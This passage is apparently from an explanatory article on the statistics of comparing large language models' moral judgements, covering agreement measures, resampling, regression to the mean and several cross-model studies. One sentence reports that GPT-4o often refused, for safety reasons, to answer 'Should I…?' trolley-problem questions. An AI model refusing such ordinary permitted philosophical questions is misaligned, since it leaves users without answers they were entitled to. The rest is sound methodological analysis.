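The choice of acts can also make agreement look worse. Suppose all five acts are serious, and model A rates them 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82 while model B rates them 100, 98, 96, 94 and 92. The correlation is still 1, and the models still differ by 10 points on every act. But alpha, which was 0.95 for the original ratings, is now −0.36, because the gap between the models is larger than the differences between the acts. When the ratings are this close together, one or two points of random variation could also reorder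 the acts and lower the correlation.

Models often give different situations the same rating. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. One used nine different scores and the other 16, while the average ratings of 940 people took 57 different values. Part of this gap is expected, because an average over many people can be almost any decimal. But nine scores for 60 situations still leave many ties, and the order of the tied situations is unknown. Researchers can reduce the number of ties by including mild and acceptable acts, or by asking which of two acts is worse, as Wasson and colleagues did.

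### How averages hide disagreement

The mean absolute difference can hide large disagreements about a few acts. Suppose one pair of models differs by 5 points on each of 100 acts, and another pair differs by 2 points on 95 acts and by 60 points on the other five. The mean absolute difference is 5.0 for the first pair and 4.9 for the second. Squaring the differences before averaging them, and then taking the square root, separates the pairs, giving 5.0 for the first and 13.6 for the second.

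A high overall agreement score for verdicts can also hide disagreement about particular acts. Madur cautions that the study's overall alpha is "dominated by easy cases" and examines the disputed scenarios separately. A study should therefore report the scenarios with the largest differences alongside the average. If those are all about euthanasia, for instance, the models may disagree about that issue specifically.

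### Repeated answers from one model

Treating a model's repeated answers to the same question as separate raters can overstate agreement between models. Suppose two models agree on half the acts, each always repeats its own verdict, and a researcher asks each of them about every act ten times. The 20 answers about an act form 190 pairs. In 90 of these pairs, both answers come from the same model, so they always match. The other 100 pairs compare different models, and half of them match on average. Agreement then appears to be 140 out of 190, or 74%, although the two models agree on only 50% of the acts.

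Hayes and Krippendorff require raters to work independently, and ten answers from one model are not independent. Madur's majority verdicts avoid this problem because each model counts as one rater. The repeated answers served as a check on noise. For any one model and reasoning setting, the verdict varied between the three answers on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

### Confidence intervals from resampling

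An agreement score also depends on which scenarios the researcher happened to include. A method called bootstrapping estimates how much. Zapf and colleagues describe the steps for N scenarios:

1. Draw N scenarios at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the models' judgements of each drawn scenario together, and calculate alpha or kappa for the new set.
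3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

In the five-act example, about a third of the new sets leave out the broken promise, the only act the models disagree on, and kappa is then almost always 1. About one set in seven includes the promise but leaves out either both acts the models called wrong or both acts they accepted, and kappa is then 0. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, so five acts are far too few to support a kappa of 0.62. With 100 scenarios and reasoning off, Madur's alpha was 0.78, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.86.

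Confidence intervals for alpha are more accurate when all the judgements of a scenario are resampled together. Hayes and Krippendorff's software instead resamples pairs of judgements and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested this procedure with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time. Resampling whole items brought the figure close to 95%.

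Related scenarios should also stay together during resampling. Half of Madur's 100 scenarios are variants of 20 base cases, with changes to the wording or the people involved, so the set contains only 70 distinct cases. Madur resampled related cases together when analysing the disputed scenarios, but resampled scenarios individually for the overall alpha, so the interval of 0.70 to 0.86 is probably somewhat too narrow.

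Resampling can't add kinds of scenario that the original set lacks. The lopsided set of 100 acts has none that both models accept, so no resampled set can have one either. Kappa therefore never rises above zero in the resampled sets, although replacing five of the original acts with ones that both models accept could raise it to 0.44. The method also assumes that the scenarios resemble a random sample of the cases that interest the researcher, which is doubtful for a hand-picked collection of trolley problems. Since resampling changes only the scenarios and not the models, the interval doesn't show how much the score would change if another developer's model were added.

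## Do models from different developers reach the same verdicts?

### MoralChoice, an early comparison

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare many models on the same moral questions. Its survey, MoralChoice, which *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* summarises, put 1,367 scenarios to 28 models from seven companies. Each scenario offers two actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 are ambiguous, including one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. The prompts asked only for a choice, and the survey predates reasoning models, so the models answered without a chain of thought.

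On the clear scenarios, most models usually chose the action that human annotators preferred. The exceptions often involved sports and games, such as faking or exaggerating a foul in basketball, which 11 of the 28 models chose to do. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models had no clear preference between the two actions, but GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and largely agreed. All four refused to assist the suicide, and all four chose to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people might die. Their probabilities of choosing a given action had a correlation of at least 0.75 for every pair of these models. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the four models similar preferences.

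The figure of 0.75 covers only models that answered with confidence and consistency and that a clustering method then grouped because they correlated most, so it doesn't describe commercial models in general. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that biases in the presentation of the options had confounded earlier results on moral judgement. The models are long out of date, but the scenarios are still useful. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reuses some of them because they are less likely than trolley problems to appear in models' training data.

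### Five families with reasoning off

Madur's May 2026 study compared newer models with reasoning off and on: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each setting, for 3,000 calls in total, and the majority of its three replies counted as its verdict.

With reasoning off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The other 21 are disputed scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set was 0.781 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.86). With reasoning on, it was 0.789, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 100 scenarios.

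Raw agreement was about 90%, meaning that two of the five models, picked at random, gave the same verdict on about 90% of the scenarios. The five models form ten pairs. All ten pairs agreed on each of the 79 unanimous scenarios, and an average of 5.4 pairs agreed on the disputed ones, which gives about 904 matches in 1,000 comparisons.

The models' 90% agreement on Madur's set covers both permissible and impermissible acts, so it isn't explained by a lopsided set of plainly wrong ones. An alpha of 0.781 with 9.6% disagreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 44% disagreement, which happens when roughly two thirds of the verdicts fall on one side and one third on the other.

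### Which scenarios divide the models?

Five of the 21 disputed scenarios are trolley problems or close relatives. Eight come from a group based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as harm, fairness, loyalty and purity. Five are from cases Madur wrote in several demographic versions, including all three versions of a case about killing an abuser. Two come from the pairs that test the effect of rewording, and one is about AI safety and a race to build more capable systems.

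Madur's discussion also names ticking-bomb torture, editing human embryos' genes, autonomous weapons and predictive policing as disputed, but none is in the paper's list of the 21. The list is the better guide because it includes the votes for 13 scenarios. "Yes" means the model called the act permissible.

| Scenario | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | No | No | Yes | No | No |
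| Loop track | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-sacrifice | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Child vs. adults | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous vehicle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effective-altruism trade-off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inheritance tax | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academic cheating | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
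| Flag desecration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consensual cannibalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Body-part commerce | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parent's crimes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

In nine of the 13 split scenarios, only one model differs from the rest. Claude is alone three times, Gemini and DeepSeek twice each, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen once each, so no model family is consistently the outlier. In the other four, Claude always gives the same verdict as GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek the same verdict as Qwen, while Gemini agrees with one pair or the other. Four scenarios are too few to establish a divide between American and Chinese developers. Across all 13, DeepSeek and Qwen agree ten times, while Claude and DeepSeek agree only four times.

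On the footbridge case, Gemini called pushing the stranger permissible because it saves more lives, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. The other four models called it impermissible with a confidence of 4, and each objected to killing an innocent person as a means or to violating that person's rights. On the lever case, all five judged the act permissible, but their confidence differed, which a yes-or-no verdict would not show. Three models gave 5, Qwen gave 4 and Claude gave 3.

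Some disagreements may come from how the question is worded. Madur asks "Should you push the stranger to save five?" but records the answer as permissible or not permissible, and an act can be permissible without being something one should do. The self-sacrifice case is a likely example. If, as its label suggests, someone can give up their own life to save others, it would be strange for four models to think this forbidden, and they may have meant only that nobody has to do it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o often refused for safety reasons when asked "Should I…?" about the trolley problem, but gave the utilitarian answer 99% of the time when asked "Is it morally permissible…?"

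### Rewording and demographic details

Madur expected small changes in wording to change verdicts, but found that they rarely did. In both settings, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten reworded pairs. For two pairs, one about a friend's fraud and one about a transplant, the models with reasoning off disagreed on one wording and all agreed on the other. Since no model changed its verdict on more than one pair, at least two models must have changed a verdict because of the wording.

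For the demographic test, Madur wrote three versions of each of ten cases and counted a model as inconsistent on a case if its verdict differed between versions. With reasoning off, DeepSeek was inconsistent on three cases, GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two, and Claude and Gemini on one. With reasoning on, every model was inconsistent on one case. Madur concludes that reasoning is a defensible default where fairness matters.

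Reasoning removed only four inconsistencies across five models, and the one that remained in each model is probably harmless. In the food theft case described earlier, DeepSeek excused the two parents in need but not the middle-class professional. None of the three versions is among the disputed scenarios, so if the replies that Madur quotes match DeepSeek's majority verdicts, all five models judged the theft the same way, and this case accounts for all of Claude's and Gemini's inconsistency. The versions differ in need as well as class, so a perfectly fair judge could treat them differently and still score one in ten for inconsistency.

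The score also doesn't show who benefits. A model that is harsher on immigrants than on citizens gets the same score as one that is harsher on citizens.

### Is agreement on the disputed scenarios near chance?

With reasoning off, alpha was 0.08 for the 21 disputed scenarios, which Madur describes as near chance, and 1.00 for the other 79. Madur acknowledges that this contrast is "mechanical", because the scenarios were grouped by whether the models agreed on them.

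When five models are not unanimous, they can only split four to one or three to two. In a four-to-one split, the four models in the majority form six agreeing pairs. In a three-to-two split, the majority forms three agreeing pairs and the minority one, which makes four. The average of 5.4 pairs over 21 scenarios fits 15 four-to-one splits and six three-to-two splits:

(15 × 6 + 6 × 4) / 21 = 114 / 21 = 5.4

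So about seven disputes in ten have a single dissenter, and the 13 published votes show the same pattern.

At most six of the ten pairs of models can agree on a disputed scenario, so the observed disagreement is at least 0.40 however similar the models are. The disagreement expected by chance is highest, at about 0.505, when the 105 verdicts divide as evenly as possible between yes and no. The highest possible alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 / 0.505, or about 0.21. The lowest is about −0.24, which occurs when every scenario splits the same way, for example four for "permissible" and one against. Any group of scenarios chosen because five models disagreed about them will have an alpha between these values. Madur's 0.08 is well into the upper half of the range.

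Even on the scenarios they dispute, Madur's models agree more than programs that answer at random would, so "near chance" makes them sound more divided than they are. If five programs judged each scenario by tossing a coin, they would be unanimous on about 6% of the scenarios. Among the rest, three-to-two splits would be twice as common as four-to-one splits, the average number of agreeing pairs would be 4.7, and alpha would be about −0.06. Coin tosses would therefore produce a single dissenter in about seven of 21 disputed scenarios, but Madur's models did so in 15 of them.

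### Does reasoning bring the models closer together?

With reasoning on, the average number of agreeing pairs on the same 21 scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The two alphas are not a fair before-and-after comparison, because every scenario that was unanimous with reasoning off had already been removed, while the remaining ones could become unanimous with reasoning on. That removal kept the first alpha from reaching 0.23, whatever the models answered.

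This problem is called regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* illustrates it with blood pressure. People whose first reading is unusually high tend to have a reading closer to average the next time, even if nothing has happened to them, because part of the first reading was random error. A doctor who treats only the people with the highest first readings will see an improvement whether or not the treatment works.

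Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes the same mistake in psychology and gives the formula for its size. If two measures have a correlation of r, and a case lies z standard deviations from the average on one, its expected distance from the average on the other is r × z standard deviations. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.28, the quarter of cases with the lowest scores on one measure averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on that measure but only 0.34 below on the other, although nothing had raised their scores. Cases with unusually high scores on one measure also tend to score closer to the average on the other, and Shanks stresses that the effect appears whichever measure a researcher uses to pick the cases. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns against a similar practice, sorting data by starting values and then treating each group's movement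 as a finding.

Madur's results fit this account. The 79 unanimous scenarios could only lose agreement, and four of them did, with Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.5 each becoming the lone dissenter on one. The disputed scenarios gained 26 agreeing pairs of models and the unanimous ones lost 16, so agreement over the whole set rose by ten pairs in 1,000, from 90.4% to 91.4%. Madur reports the four new disputes and warns against concluding that reasoning always improves agreement, but the study's main claim is still based on the 21 disputed scenarios.

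The result reverses if the scenarios are chosen for being disputed with reasoning on instead of off. Madur's averages imply that between four and nine of the 21 became unanimous with reasoning on. If six did, the remaining 15 and the four new disputes make 19 scenarios that are disputed with reasoning on. If all six had also been four-to-one splits, the models average 5.5 agreeing pairs on these 19 with reasoning on and 6.2 with it off. A researcher who had started from this group would have reported that reasoning makes models agree less. The direction is the same for every number from four to nine.

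The statistical tests in the paper don't account for this, because they take the 21 scenarios as given. They are also inconclusive. A test of the change in each scenario's agreement gave a p-value of 0.026, or 0.038 with related scenarios grouped together. Madur made about 20 comparisons and didn't correct for their number. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20, giving 0.0025, and neither p-value is below that. The 95% interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.06 to 0.36, which includes zero. Madur calls the effect "suggestive rather than confirmatory", which is fair for the statistics but leaves out the selection.

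### What a second run would settle

The simplest check is to ask all the questions again with reasoning off. Random variation between replies would explain the whole rise if the 21 scenarios then averaged about 6.7 agreeing pairs, and none of it if they stayed at 5.4. Researchers could also use the second run as the baseline, by picking the disputed scenarios from the first run and comparing the reasoning-on results with the second.

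Agreement would probably rise only a little in a second run. Each model's three replies differed on at most seven of the 100 scenarios, so at most 35 of the 500 majority verdicts with reasoning off came from a two-to-one vote. A model that gives its preferred verdict two times out of three would lose that majority in about 26% of repeats. If all 35 verdicts were that uncertain, about nine would change, and some of those changes would create disagreement instead of removing it. By comparison, turning reasoning on changed one verdict each for Claude and Gemini, eight for DeepSeek, nine for Qwen and between one and nine for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek and Qwen, which account for most of these changes, ran at a temperature of zero, where identical questions should get nearly identical answers.

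This low variation counts against random replies as the main explanation. It doesn't rule out regression to the mean, which needs only an imperfect correlation between the two settings, whatever the cause. Some verdicts are close calls that almost any change to the input could reverse, such as a synonym in the question or a few tokens of reasoning, whether or not they contain a good argument. Repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of zero can't detect this sensitivity.

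A better control would be to run reworded scenarios with reasoning off. Madur's data already include two such cases. The models disagreed about the fraud and transplant scenarios in one wording, but in the other they agreed unanimously on both without reasoning. Two cases prove little, but they show that models can agree on a disputed scenario for reasons unrelated to deliberation. If rewording all 21 scenarios raised the average by about one pair, reasoning would not be needed to explain the rise. If the average stayed near 5.4, reasoning would be the better explanation.

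### The same verdict under different labels

Madur also had each model name the ethical framework behind its verdict. Gemini called 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5's most common label was deontological, at 41%. DeepSeek used the two labels almost equally. Models that favored different labels still reached the same verdict most of the time.

Turning reasoning on changed the labels more often than the verdicts. Claude changed 1% of its verdicts and 9% of its labels, Gemini 1% and 10%, DeepSeek 8% and 19%, and Qwen 9% and 15%. Madur takes this to mean that reasoning changes how a model labels its rationale more often than it changes the verdict. But when the same model was asked the same question repeatedly in the same setting, labels also varied more, on up to 22 of the 100 scenarios compared with up to seven for verdicts. Ordinary variation might therefore account for much of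 the relabelling.

It is also doubtful that the labels describe how the models reason. Madur counted phrases typical of each framework, such as "greatest good" or "mere means", in the chains of thought and compared the most frequent framework with the label. The two matched in at least 90% of cases for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but in only 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Only 25 of Claude's 286 texts contained any of the phrases, because Claude tends to write about things like respecting a person's autonomy without using textbook terms. Madur therefore doesn't conclude that Claude's labels are wrong.

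### Limits of the comparison

The study's only author wrote the scenarios, all in English and many modelled on those of Western philosophers such as Philippa Foot, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Peter Singer. The study had no human participants, so its claim that models divide where people do relies on the philosophical literature, in which academic cheating and inheritance tax are not obvious hard cases. It tested one version from each model family, and the Gemini version was a smaller model whose reasoning may not have been fully off. A disagreement between Claude and Gemini could therefore be due to the developer, the model's size or its age.

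With reasoning on, the models also reasoned for very different lengths, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Claude changed one verdict in 100, and Qwen changed nine. With so few models, the link between longer reasoning and more changed verdicts may be a coincidence, but Claude's result doesn't show that its verdicts would stay the same if it reasoned at length.

The prompt may have influenced even the verdicts given without reasoning. It presented the task as part of a moral philosophy study and instructed the models to analyse the scenario carefully and supply a framework, reasons and a principle. Although the models gave their reasons after the verdict, they already had the instruction to justify it, which may have led them to favour verdicts with a well-known defence. Fourie and colleagues asked only for an immediate sense of wrongness, which is closer to a quick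 judgement.

### Everyday disputes

Agreement is lower when the scenarios come from ordinary life. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each gave a verdict, followed by a paragraph of explanation. The study tested reasoning models separately, so these verdicts came without a chain of thought. Pairs of models agreed on 63% to 77% of the posts, averaging 71%, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.62.

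The models disagreed with each other on 23% to 37% of the posts, which is more than random variation can account for. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of the posts, and DeepSeek, the least consistent of the four, did so on 87%.

The answer format explains part of the difference from Madur's 90%. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. In one post, the narrator questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three models blamed no one and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. That counts as a disagreement, although all four would have agreed if asked only whether the narrator did wrong. On the other hand, the 71% is higher partly because one verdict was so common. The models blamed the other person in 56% of their verdicts, so a program that always did so would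 match a model on 56% of the posts, on average.

The scenarios also differ. A trolley problem gives all the relevant facts in two sentences and has standard answers in the literature. A post about a quarrel over tea is long and one-sided, so the models have to decide which details matter. The models tested on the posts were also older than Madur's, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the format, the scenarios or the models. To find out, researchers would need to have the same newer models give two-way verdicts on everyday posts.

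van Nuenen and Sachdeva also offer evidence that disagreement gathers on certain scenarios, and it avoids the circularity in Madur's split because their measure of difficulty doesn't depend on agreement. They ran reasoning models on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts and had another model mark where the chains of thought went back to check or reconsider a conclusion. When one model did this on a scenario, the others did so 85% of the time. On scenarios with a lot of such checking, agreement between the models was 25%, compared with 82% where there was little. These models had reasoning on, so the figures don't carry over directly to immediate verdicts, but they suggest that some scenarios are hard for every family.

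## Do wrongness ratings match across developers and versions?

Two models can both label an act impermissible but rate its wrongness differently. Fourie and colleagues collected wrongness ratings from only two models, but Kirgis collected them from models by six developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model rated 116 one-sentence scenes, called vignettes, from 0 to 4. The 21 listed models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Most families have several versions, but none are from 2026.

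The models probably produced some of these ratings with reasoning on. Kirgis averages the ratings from all of each developer's models. OpenAI's models include the reasoning model o3-mini, and one of DeepSeek's two is the reasoning model R1.

### The moral foundations vignettes

Scott Clifford and colleagues published the vignettes in 2015 to test moral foundations theory, which explains moral disagreement by the different weights people give to a few basic concerns. Each vignette violates one of six foundations:

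| Foundation | What violates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Cruelty | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | Cheating | A student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam |
| Liberty | Controlling others | A man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party |
| Loyalty | Letting down one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
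| Authority | Disobedience | A girl takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders |
| Sanctity | Degrading or impure acts | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |

In another group of vignettes, someone only breaks a social norm, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. These vignettes test whether a model rates merely odd behaviour as morally wrong.

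In earlier research that Kirgis cites, American liberals gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weighted these five foundations more equally.

### How the ratings differ by developer

The models put the foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness as a nationally representative sample of Americans did. Kirgis also compared the ratings themselves by subtracting the average human rating of each vignette from the model's rating. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong.

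The gap was widest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Kirgis interprets the overall pattern as a liberal slant, but also suggests that the loyalty result could arise because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year, for example, may be telling the truth. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing disloyal acts that involve honesty, such as reporting a colleague's fraud, with ones that don't, such as leaving a struggling team for a better one.

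The developers' models also differed on social norms. Meta's and xAI's models rated these vignettes at least as harshly as people did, while the other developers' models rated them about 0 on average.

Kirgis used principal component analysis to find which models resemble one another. The method treats a model that rates 100 vignettes as a point in a space with 100 dimensions, one for each vignette. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the next-largest spread, and plots the models on these two. Models far apart on the plot gave clearly different ratings, while those close together usually gave similar ones, although they may still differ in the dimensions left out.

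Models from the same developer tended to lie close together. The most noticeable cluster contained OpenAI's models, except for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first direction mostly reflected how harshly a model rated disloyalty. The second separated models harsher about sanctity from those harsher about fairness and liberty.

The probability formula is probably not the main cause of the cluster. It may slightly lower the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models, but if it had created a false cluster, xAI's models should be near OpenAI's. They are instead closer to the human average, along with Meta's and DeepSeek's.

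The small sample is a more serious problem. The analysis covers 16 sets of responses, fewer than three per developer. The paper lists 21 models, and Kirgis doesn't explain the difference. Grok 2 and Grok 3 lie close together, but this is weak evidence that xAI gives its models a characteristic morality, because successive versions may share training data and methods. Kirgis says the clusters are consistent with an effect of post-training, but that the study can't establish where in training the differences arise.

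In their comments, xAI's models used words about care and fairness less often than OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models did, a pattern similar to that in the ratings. This adds little independent evidence, because the comments came after the ratings, which could have influenced what the models wrote.

For almost all developers, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They rated violations of loyalty and authority more mildly, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly. This doesn't show whether models from different developers increasingly disagree with one another. If the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rated disloyalty more mildly, they could agree less with people and more with one another. Kirgis doesn't calculate agreement between pairs of models, so the study has no equivalent of Madur's alpha for verdicts.

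### Similar choices across families

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, where they describe the value preferences of nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models as "remarkably homogeneous". For each of 1,079 dilemmas, the model picked one of six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. In one dilemma, a manager discovers a security flaw that could expose users' personal data. The care option is to tell the affected users at once and help them, the loyalty option is to fix the flaw internally with the team, and the authority option is to follow the instructions of higher management.

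None of the nine is a reasoning model, but Jotautaitė and colleagues don't state whether the models could write out reasons before choosing. The table shows how often five of them chose each foundation:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Authority | Sanctity | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 33% | 18% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 28% | 37% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 29% | 13% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
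| Llama 3.1 405B | 31% | 34% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% | 17% | 7% | 37% | 3% | 6% |

The first four models have very similar profiles, while Llama 3 70B chose authority most often. But similar profiles don't show that the models chose the same action in the same dilemma. If GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5's choices were unrelated, the two would still match in about 25% of the dilemmas:

0.29 × 0.28 + 0.33 × 0.37 + 0.18 × 0.15 + 0.09 × 0.11 + 0.07 × 0.06 + 0.04 × 0.03 ≈ 0.25

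Given the same profiles, the choices could also match in as many as 94% of dilemmas. Jotautaitė and colleagues would need to compare the choices dilemma by dilemma to find out which figure is closer to the actual rate of agreement.

The similarity may also come partly from how the options are written. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality, and Jotautaitė and colleagues concede that it is difficult to make all six options equally convincing. In the dilemma about a security flaw, the sanctity option is to halt all other projects and concentrate on "cleansing the software". Models with quite different values could all reject that option because it seems like an odd business decision.

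### The same priorities at different strengths

Both findings can be true, because models can rank moral concerns alike and still differ in how strongly they respond to each. Suppose model A rates cruelty 3.4 and disloyalty 2.4, while model B rates them 3.5 and 1.2. If each model has to choose between the two and avoids the one it rates as more wrong, both will choose disloyalty every time, even though their ratings of it differ by 1.2 points.

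Jotautaitė and colleagues also offered each action by itself and recorded how often a model agreed to take it. All nine models accepted care options most often and loyalty options least often, but at different rates. GPT-4 accepted 95% of care options and 62% of loyalty options, while Claude 3 accepted 65% and 16%. The order of the other categories also varied, with sanctity second for GPT-4 and fairness second for Claude 3.

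Part of this gap probably has little to do with morality. GPT-4 accepted more options than Claude 3 for every foundation, so it may have been more inclined to say yes in general. Ratings can be skewed in a similar way, because a model that tends to use high numbers will seem stricter about everything. That can't fully explain Kirgis's results, in which the models were harsher than people about some foundations and milder about others.

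Jotautaitė and colleagues consider the models' preferences inconsistent. Llama 3 70B is a better example of this than GPT-4o. With all six options available, Llama chose authority more often than care (37% to 31%), but when it saw the options separately, it accepted 70% of the authority options and 93% of the care options. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the sanctity options by themselves but chose only 7% of them over the other five. Those answers don't contradict each other, because someone can approve of several actions and still prefer one of them.

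### Do models match human ratings?

Another way to compare models is by how closely each one matches people. In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings. They showed the model 16 scenarios, then tested it on 464 others from five papers, including Clifford's vignettes. Dillion and colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote", but it encouraged a debate about whether models could stand in for people in psychology experiments.

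If two models each had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.95² − (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.81. High correlations with people therefore imply that models rank acts in a similar order.

However, a correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach when the scenarios range from very good to very bad. Those that Dillion and colleagues used included saving someone from being hit by a car as well as stealing a parking space. Suppose half the acts in a set are good and half are bad, and that human ratings average +3 for the good ones and −3 for the bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A program that printed only "+3" for good acts and "−3" for bad ones would have this correlation with the human ratings:

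r = 3 / √(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

The program can't tell murder from a rude remark. GPT-3.5 may well have done better than that, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

Dillion and colleagues also mention cases where GPT-3.5 disagreed with people. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Its leniency toward the coaches resembles the mild loyalty ratings that Kirgis later found in newer models.

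In 2025, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues challenged the use of correlation to measure agreement. They ran the experiment, summarised by Ohio State University, in which two OpenAI models used few different scores. These were GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model from the 2023 study. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

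A correlation can't detect this kind of exaggeration. Almeida and colleagues found a similar tendency when they repeated eight psychology experiments with models from four developers. The models often exaggerated effects that were present in people, partly because their answers varied less than people's did. The models differed in how closely they matched people, and GPT-4 was clearly the closest.

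In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that recent papers have overstated the empirical case against models' moral reasoning, and they list Grizzard's paper among the sceptical work. But their evidence comes from models writing criteria for analysing a dilemma, not rating how wrong an act is. A model could identify all the relevant considerations and still rate the act a point too high.

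Exaggeration also doesn't explain the low ratings for disloyalty, since a model that exaggerated the human pattern would rate disloyal acts as worse than people do. Almeida and colleagues ask whether all models depart from people in the same way or each has a psychology of its own. Kirgis's results suggest some of both, because most models rated disloyalty as less wrong than people did, but how much less varied by developer.

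### Do newer versions give the same judgements?

The largest comparison of versions used choices instead of ratings. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment about driverless cars in unavoidable accidents. Each model answered "Case 1" or "Case 2" to choose which of two groups would survive. Most models judged 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. The sample included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, but most of the others had no hidden chain of thought.

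The scenarios varied nine attributes, including the number of people, their age and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. For each attribute, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated how much it influenced the choice, on a scale from −1 to 1. If pedestrians compete with passengers, an effect of +0.7 means that the model saves the pedestrians about 85% of the time, and −0.7 means that it saves them about 15% of the time. People had a slight preference for pedestrians, with an effect of 0.1. Several models reversed their preference from one version to the next:

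| Earlier version | Effect | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 | −0.7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 | +0.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about +0.5 | GPT-4, January 2024 | about +0.5 |

After Anthropic's updates, Sonnet switched from favoring passengers to favoring pedestrians, while Haiku did the reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferences could not have been predicted from those of Claude 3 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4, by contrast, hardly changed on any attribute over ten months.

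Updates also changed how similar the models were to people overall. bin Ahmad and Takemoto measured this as a distance across all nine attributes:

d = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the effect of attribute i on the model's choices and hᵢ is its effect on people's. GPT-4 was closest to people, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8, while the newer GPT-4o was at 0.9 to 1.0. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 with one update, then rose slightly to 1.0. The researchers conclude that updates don't reliably bring models closer to human preferences.

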